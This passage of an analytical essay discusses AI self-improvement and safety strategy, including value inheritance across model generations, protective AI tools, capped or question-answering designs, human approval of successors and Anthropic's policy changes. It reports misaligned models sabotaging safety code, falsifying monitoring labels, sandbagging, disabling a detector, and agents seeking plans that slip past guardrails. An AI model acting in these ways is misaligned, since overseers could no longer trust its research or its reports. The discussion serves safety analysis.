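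Those questions were easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether a scenario measures the right thing, or whether an AI assistant left out a more revealing test. An assistant that wanted to hide something wouldn't need to falsify data if it could get people to run an experiment that was unlikely to find it. Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write all their test questions. Anyone can read them, but that doesn't show what other questions the model might have written.

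There are already signs that AI models' safety work can't be taken on trust. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked their misaligned model to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Anthropic has since described frontier models from several developers sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. It is also testing ways to train against deliberate underperformance on tasks such as alignment research. Such underperformance is hard to detect because nobody knows how good the research would otherwise have been. If an AI made every research idea slightly worse, people might just conclude that alignment was difficult.

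How well people can check research done by AI therefore depends on the kind of result. A small, trusted program can check a mathematical proof, and people can repeat an experiment with different models. It is much harder to verify advice about which experiments to run or whether the evidence is good enough to release a new model, and a more capable AI will probably give more of this advice. Using several unrelated models would help, unless they had learned the same faults from one another's text.

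### Which way the findings point

The best evidence that good values could pass on easily comes from Tice and colleagues, because they changed only the training documents and the benefit extended to questions those documents hadn't covered. Kutasov and colleagues found that benefits extended similarly in much stronger models. Roe and colleagues' twenty-cycle runs also fit this view, since an openly expressed trait held steady with enough data alone, as does the finding that ordinary models almost always had their successor follow the operator.

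Emergent misalignment is evidence against good values passing easily from one model to the next, since a narrow mistake in training can undo good behaviour far beyond the subject of the mistake. The growth of traits under continual preference training, the behaviour with a hidden trigger, the Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled detector and Lindsey's judgement also count against easy inheritance. But none of this shows that bad values generally spread more easily than good ones. In the one experiment that directly compared documents about good and bad AI behaviour, the documents about good behaviour had by far the larger effect.

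Some findings fit either view. Subliminal learning can presumably carry a good trait as readily as a bad one, and whether the slow fading that Vo and colleagues saw is welcome depends on whether the hidden trait is good. The untrained models' tendency to give a successor their own preferences would preserve both good and bad ones. The growing concentration of values in commercial models is good only if the values are. SAHOO's index doesn't distinguish improvement from corruption, and Gray Swan's rates describe today's models without showing what they would pass on.

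A more decisive experiment would let each model choose the training data for the next and keep the weights between generations, which Vo and colleagues suggest as a next step for their own work. Researchers would hold back a fixed set of tests, including some for triggered behaviour, and would examine the models' internal activity as well as their answers. This could show whether faults tend to grow or shrink when a model has real influence over its successor, which no existing experiment can show. Even ten generations would be too few to detect a 1% chance of failure at each step.

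## Can AI protect us without a self-improving superintelligence?

Nobody has shown that an AI's goals would survive a long chain of successors, so it makes sense to ask how much AI could protect people without starting such a chain. Some researchers want to build AI tools for particular dangers. Others would build powerful AI that has no lasting goals to pass on, or would keep people in charge of each step in improving AI systems. These proposals differ in how much they could achieve and how many people would have to cooperate.

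### How many people have to cooperate

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorts strategies by how much cooperation they need. One determined group with enough talent and money can carry out a local strategy. A majority strategy works only if most members of some large body, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, act as it requires. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses. He thinks majority strategies take decades and mostly fail, and that unanimous ones are almost hopeless.

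Suppose ten companies could build a dangerous AI, and each has a 95% chance of keeping a promise not to, independently of the others. The chance that at least six keep it is over 99.9%, but the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

The strategy AI requires depends on facts outside anyone's control. If a single bad AI couldn't cause a catastrophe on its own, it would be enough for most developers to be careful, and laws could deal with the rest. If the first AI to pass some threshold would gain a decisive lead, one careful group could settle the outcome by getting there first, but it would have to succeed on its first try. If any bad AI could cause a catastrophe that no good AI could prevent, every developer would have to be careful, and Yudkowsky thinks humanity is doomed in that case. In 2008 he expected sharp jumps in intelligence, so he planned mainly for the case where the first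 AI to pass the threshold determines the outcome.

### Tools for particular dangers

Speeding up a useful tool is appealing largely because it is a local strategy. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe a plan in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) to speed up tools that help people understand what is coming, tools that help them cooperate, and tools aimed at specific risks. They thought that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

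Tools for understanding include forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers and AI that helps with philosophical questions. A forecasting system with a good public track record could be especially useful to rival governments, because if both trusted it, they would at least expect the same things to happen.

Tools for cooperation include automated negotiators and AI arms inspectors. A human inspector who has seen a warhead remembers its design, but software could report only that the count was correct and erase everything else. Both countries would still need to verify that the software had done this. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that such tools could help a small group take and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments might start a race to threaten others first, or lock in important choices before people are wise enough to make them.

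Better DNA screening and machine-checked software are tools for specific risks. Automated alignment research is the tool with the most at stake. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that enough spending on computing could make an otherwise impossible deadline achievable. An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 offers a little evidence for this. A team of Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or roughly $22 an hour.

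The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Many of the hardest alignment questions have no scoring rule, so this experiment was probably a best case for automated research.

### How to speed a tool up

Collecting the data a tool needs can speed up its development. A system that warns leaders about bad decisions could learn from a record of past mistakes, and one that automates a science could learn from researchers' working notes. A good test of performance also helps, because developers can train against it. Engineers can also build software around an existing model to make it better at the task, which may be worthwhile even if the next model makes their work obsolete.

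As AI does more of the research, progress on a tool will depend more on how much computing power it gets, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to persuade companies and governments to reserve some for protective work. The last obstacle is adoption. A health agency that has never used an AI monitoring system may need a better interface, stronger privacy protections or a supplier it trusts before it will rely on one.

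None of this is likely to make a tool arrive decades sooner, since companies will build the profitable ones anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect gains of weeks or months for commercially attractive tools and perhaps years for neglected ones. Small gains can still be valuable when AI is improving quickly. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months by June 2026. At that rate, a defender using a model eight months old can automate tasks only a quarter as long as those an attacker can automate with the newest one.

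A few months could also reverse the order in which a danger and its defence arrive. Suppose AI makes a new kind of attack possible in month 10, the defence is due in month 14, and there is a 2% chance of an attack in each month between them. The risk of an attack before the defence arrives is then about 8%. Getting the defence two months sooner would halve that risk and four months sooner would remove it, but speeding it up further would not reduce it any more. The order matters even more for defences that work only if they come first. For example, a better way to check an AI's goals is of little use once a misaligned AI controls the checks.

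### Whether the tools speed up AI itself

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, consider whether their plan would also make superintelligence arrive sooner. They expect a negotiation tool, for example, to have little effect. It might attract investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from work on more powerful models. Automated research is different, because a system that can do alignment research can probably do much of the research that makes AI more capable.

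They suggest weighing the benefit of having the tool earlier against the preparation time lost. If superintelligence is 30 months away and a research tool brings it six months closer, researchers would have to work 25% faster to fit as much safety research as before into the remaining 24 months. But if the tool made all AI research 25% faster, superintelligence would arrive in 24 months. A tool that speeds up safety and capabilities research equally therefore adds no safety research, and it leaves less time for work that still happens at human speed, such as passing laws and building vaccine factories.

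This is a serious difficulty because the most valuable tool on the list is also the most likely to hasten the danger. The objection is much weaker for tools such as pathogen monitoring.

Market forces might also make the effort pointless. If a charity pays for a tool that a company was about to build, it may only displace the company's investment. And if AI makes such work nearly free a year later, the charity could have spent its money on something else. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this and recommend tools that the market neglects, along with work that is slow to automate, such as biological experiments.

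### Differential development and defensive acceleration

*Differential technological development*, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It can also include slowing the dangerous ones down. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's plan applies only the speeding-up part to AI. They prefer this approach because hardly anyone objects to better protection, whereas trying to slow a technology turns everyone who wants it into an opponent. Like Yudkowsky, they also think speeding up a technology is easier than slowing one down.

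Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal in 2023 called *defensive acceleration*. He wanted faster progress on technologies that favour defence over attack, especially those that don't concentrate power. Clean air and secure software fit this description, but a global AI police force would not, because it would concentrate power even if it prevented many attacks. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their plan as a version of defensive acceleration specialised to AI, with more focus on existential risk than on defending society in general.

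The same logic could apply to whole approaches to AI. Their appendices suggest favouring agents built around language models, whose steps people can read, over agents trained end to end, whose reasoning is harder to follow. Backing an approach might have a more lasting effect than backing any single tool because later systems build on earlier ones. But the richest developers often decide which approach wins, and backing one may speed up AI in general more than backing a tool.

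### Many services in place of one mind

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a design that would provide superhuman abilities without a superhuman agent. In this model, called comprehensive AI services, the abilities are spread across many systems that each perform a limited task. Someone who wanted a vaccine might use one system to propose proteins, another to predict side effects and a third to look for flaws in the plan. None of these systems would need a goal beyond its own task.

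Developing new services would itself be a service, so Drexler's model still involves recursive improvement, with AI helping to improve AI, perhaps very quickly. But the model avoids a single agent that rewrites itself and has to preserve its goals, because developers would choose the purpose of each new service. Drexler also argues that strongly self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness just as they became easy to build, because superintelligent services would already exist.

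AI development in 2026 partly fits Drexler's model. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and an automated Claude reviewer checks each change. But the writer and the reviewer are versions of one general model, so they may share faults. The company's agents can also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, which makes them much more like open-ended assistants than like a translation service. Drexler thought that general agents would offer no compelling advantage over services, but AI companies seem to have concluded otherwise.

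If customers prefer an agent that takes a broad goal and works out how to achieve it, a company that sells only narrow services will lose business to one that sells agents. Drexler accepts that advanced services could also help people build dangerous agents and make malicious people more powerful.

### An AI that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues proposed a stricter limit in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would be built to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system could help people study diseases. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action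 if that chance was too high.

A guardrail like this has to be extremely strict. Suppose it allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and agents around the world take a billion actions a day. If the risk of every action were just under the limit, about 1,000 actions a day would cause serious harm. Most actions would be far safer, but a misaligned agent might look for plans that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe.

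A question-answering system is also fairly easy to turn into an agent. A short program could ask the system which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, and ask again. The developers could refuse to write such a program, but someone else who obtained a copy of the system might write it.

### What capped systems cannot stop

Yudkowsky objects to limited designs because somebody else can build an unlimited one. In 2008 he considered AIs that choose not to increase their abilities past a fixed point. He argued that if these AIs can neither defeat uncapped AIs nor stop people from building them, they "cancel out of the equation". Developers would carry on until one of them built a superintelligence, and the capped AIs would not affect whether its goals were good.

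That conclusion is too strong, because limited AI could still affect when superintelligence arrives and how safe it is. In the survival model, humanity's best chance of survival was about 80% when launching today carried a 20% risk and other dangers carried a risk of 1% a year. If limited AI cut the other dangers to 0.1% a year and doubled the pace of safety research, the best chance would rise to about 96%.

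However, getting that 96% means waiting 30 years. If there were a 5% chance each year that someone would launch a superintelligence without waiting, the chance within 30 years would be about 79%. One group can build a limited AI on its own, but the benefit of waiting depends on everyone else waiting too.

Limited AI could help enforce the wait, for example by checking whether data centres were complying with a treaty. Governments would still have to agree to the treaty. They would also have to act on violations, since an AI powerful enough to stop every violator without their help would hardly count as limited.

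### Human approval of each generation

Another approach lets AI improve AI but requires people to approve each step. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, proposed a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. If people really understood each successor before approving it, they could correct errors in its goals at every generation, instead of relying on a long chain of AI systems to pass those goals on intact.

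The hard part is defining approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that it remains unclear what counts as meaningful human approval. A manager who explicitly approves a new model after reading a ten-page summary written by the old one might know only what the old model included.

People may also have too little time to check the work. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need eight hours to review eight times as much. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Automated review can help, but Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, even if it had checked every change.

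### Minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues tried to define the minimum developers should do, drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They set two thresholds and recommended two safeguards for each.

A company reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe. It should rely on AI to judge the safety evidence only if it has a compelling reason to trust that AI. It should also be able to detect agents misusing its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

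The second threshold is higher, and Clymer and colleagues say AI may never reach it. AI agents would cross it if they could improve enough within about a year to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, developers should quickly tell their governments about any catastrophic risk that emerges, and have security good enough to stop spies, employees and the AI itself from stealing the software.

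Anthropic may already have crossed the first threshold. If AI makes staff *k* times as productive, giving it up would cut their output by a fraction 1 − 1/*k*. Laying off half the staff would cut output by about half, so the company crosses the threshold once *k* is above 2. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate of *k* was about 4. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but it would have to be below 2 for the company not to have crossed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started then would probably have been too late.

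The safeguards are sensible, and a company can adopt most of them alone. But they don't bind anyone, and Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. A careful company also gains little protection if a rival ignores the safeguards. Good security helps by limiting how many groups have the most dangerous software. If anyone can steal a self-improving system, a strategy that needed only most groups to cooperate would need all of them to.

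Governments could make the safeguards compulsory. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that in June 2026 the US ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its newest model, Claude Fable 5, days after the model's release. This was the government's first such order to an AI company, and the newsletter suggests that it could similarly forbid companies from fully automating AI development. An executive order had also asked companies to share new models with the government 30 days before general release, but a company could still use a model internally for months to build its successor before releasing either one.

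Bostrom recommends a pause before full deployment. The front-runner can start this pause alone, but once it has used up its lead, the pause requires all the leading companies to take part.

### Building first in order to build safely

Anthropic's strategy is to compete at the frontier while trying to be more careful than its rivals. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven people left OpenAI to found the company in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

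For several years, the company backed this up with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI ability and the protections each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This was a local commitment, since it applied whatever other companies did.

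Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a fixed trigger with more flexible responses. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, external review and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised it four more times by July.

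*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that defends the change but speaks only for its author, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the new version sets no requirements that must be met before a release, and that Anthropic now commits to strong safety measures only while it is in the lead. Both points seem fair. Anthropic did not break its rules, but many people had thought the promise was firmer than it was.

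When Anthropic called for a global pause option in June, it indicated that it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers might catch up. In Yudkowsky's terms, the company had decided that pausing is a majority strategy, which one company can't carry out. Many of its staff do want a pause. Amodei and Kaplan both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies backing an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). By July 28 it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

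### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control but "races to build it first". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers specifically accuse Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, abandoning its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

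*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They include Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the theorem about incomplete goals, also signed. People with such different aims can't all want the same remedy, so the signatures are better evidence that the signatories distrust Anthropic than that they support any particular alternative.

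City AM quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction, on the company's reasoning: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves." The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a critique from outside the safety movement, instead disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI.

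The argument for building first can be correct, but it depends on how other companies react. Suppose a superintelligence built by a careful company would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and one built by a rival would carry 30%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the average risk is 20%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this raises the two risks to 15% and 45%, the average is 30% again and competing hasn't reduced the risk. Each company may also believe that it is the careful one, in which case most of them are wrong.

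There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced others for the better. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's scaling policy became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A company that had stayed out of the race might not have had that influence. It is harder to measure how much Anthropic has made its rivals hurry. Its recent share sale raised more than $81 billion, which will presumably pay for faster as well as safer progress.

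*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach could work if safety mainly requires competent people who care about it, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that. In the example above, someone who thinks the target is very small might put the careful company's risk at 95% and its rivals' at 99%. The careful company's presence in the race would then lower the risk by only two percentage points, even if nobody hurried, and a modest chance of an agreement to stop would be worth more than that reduction.
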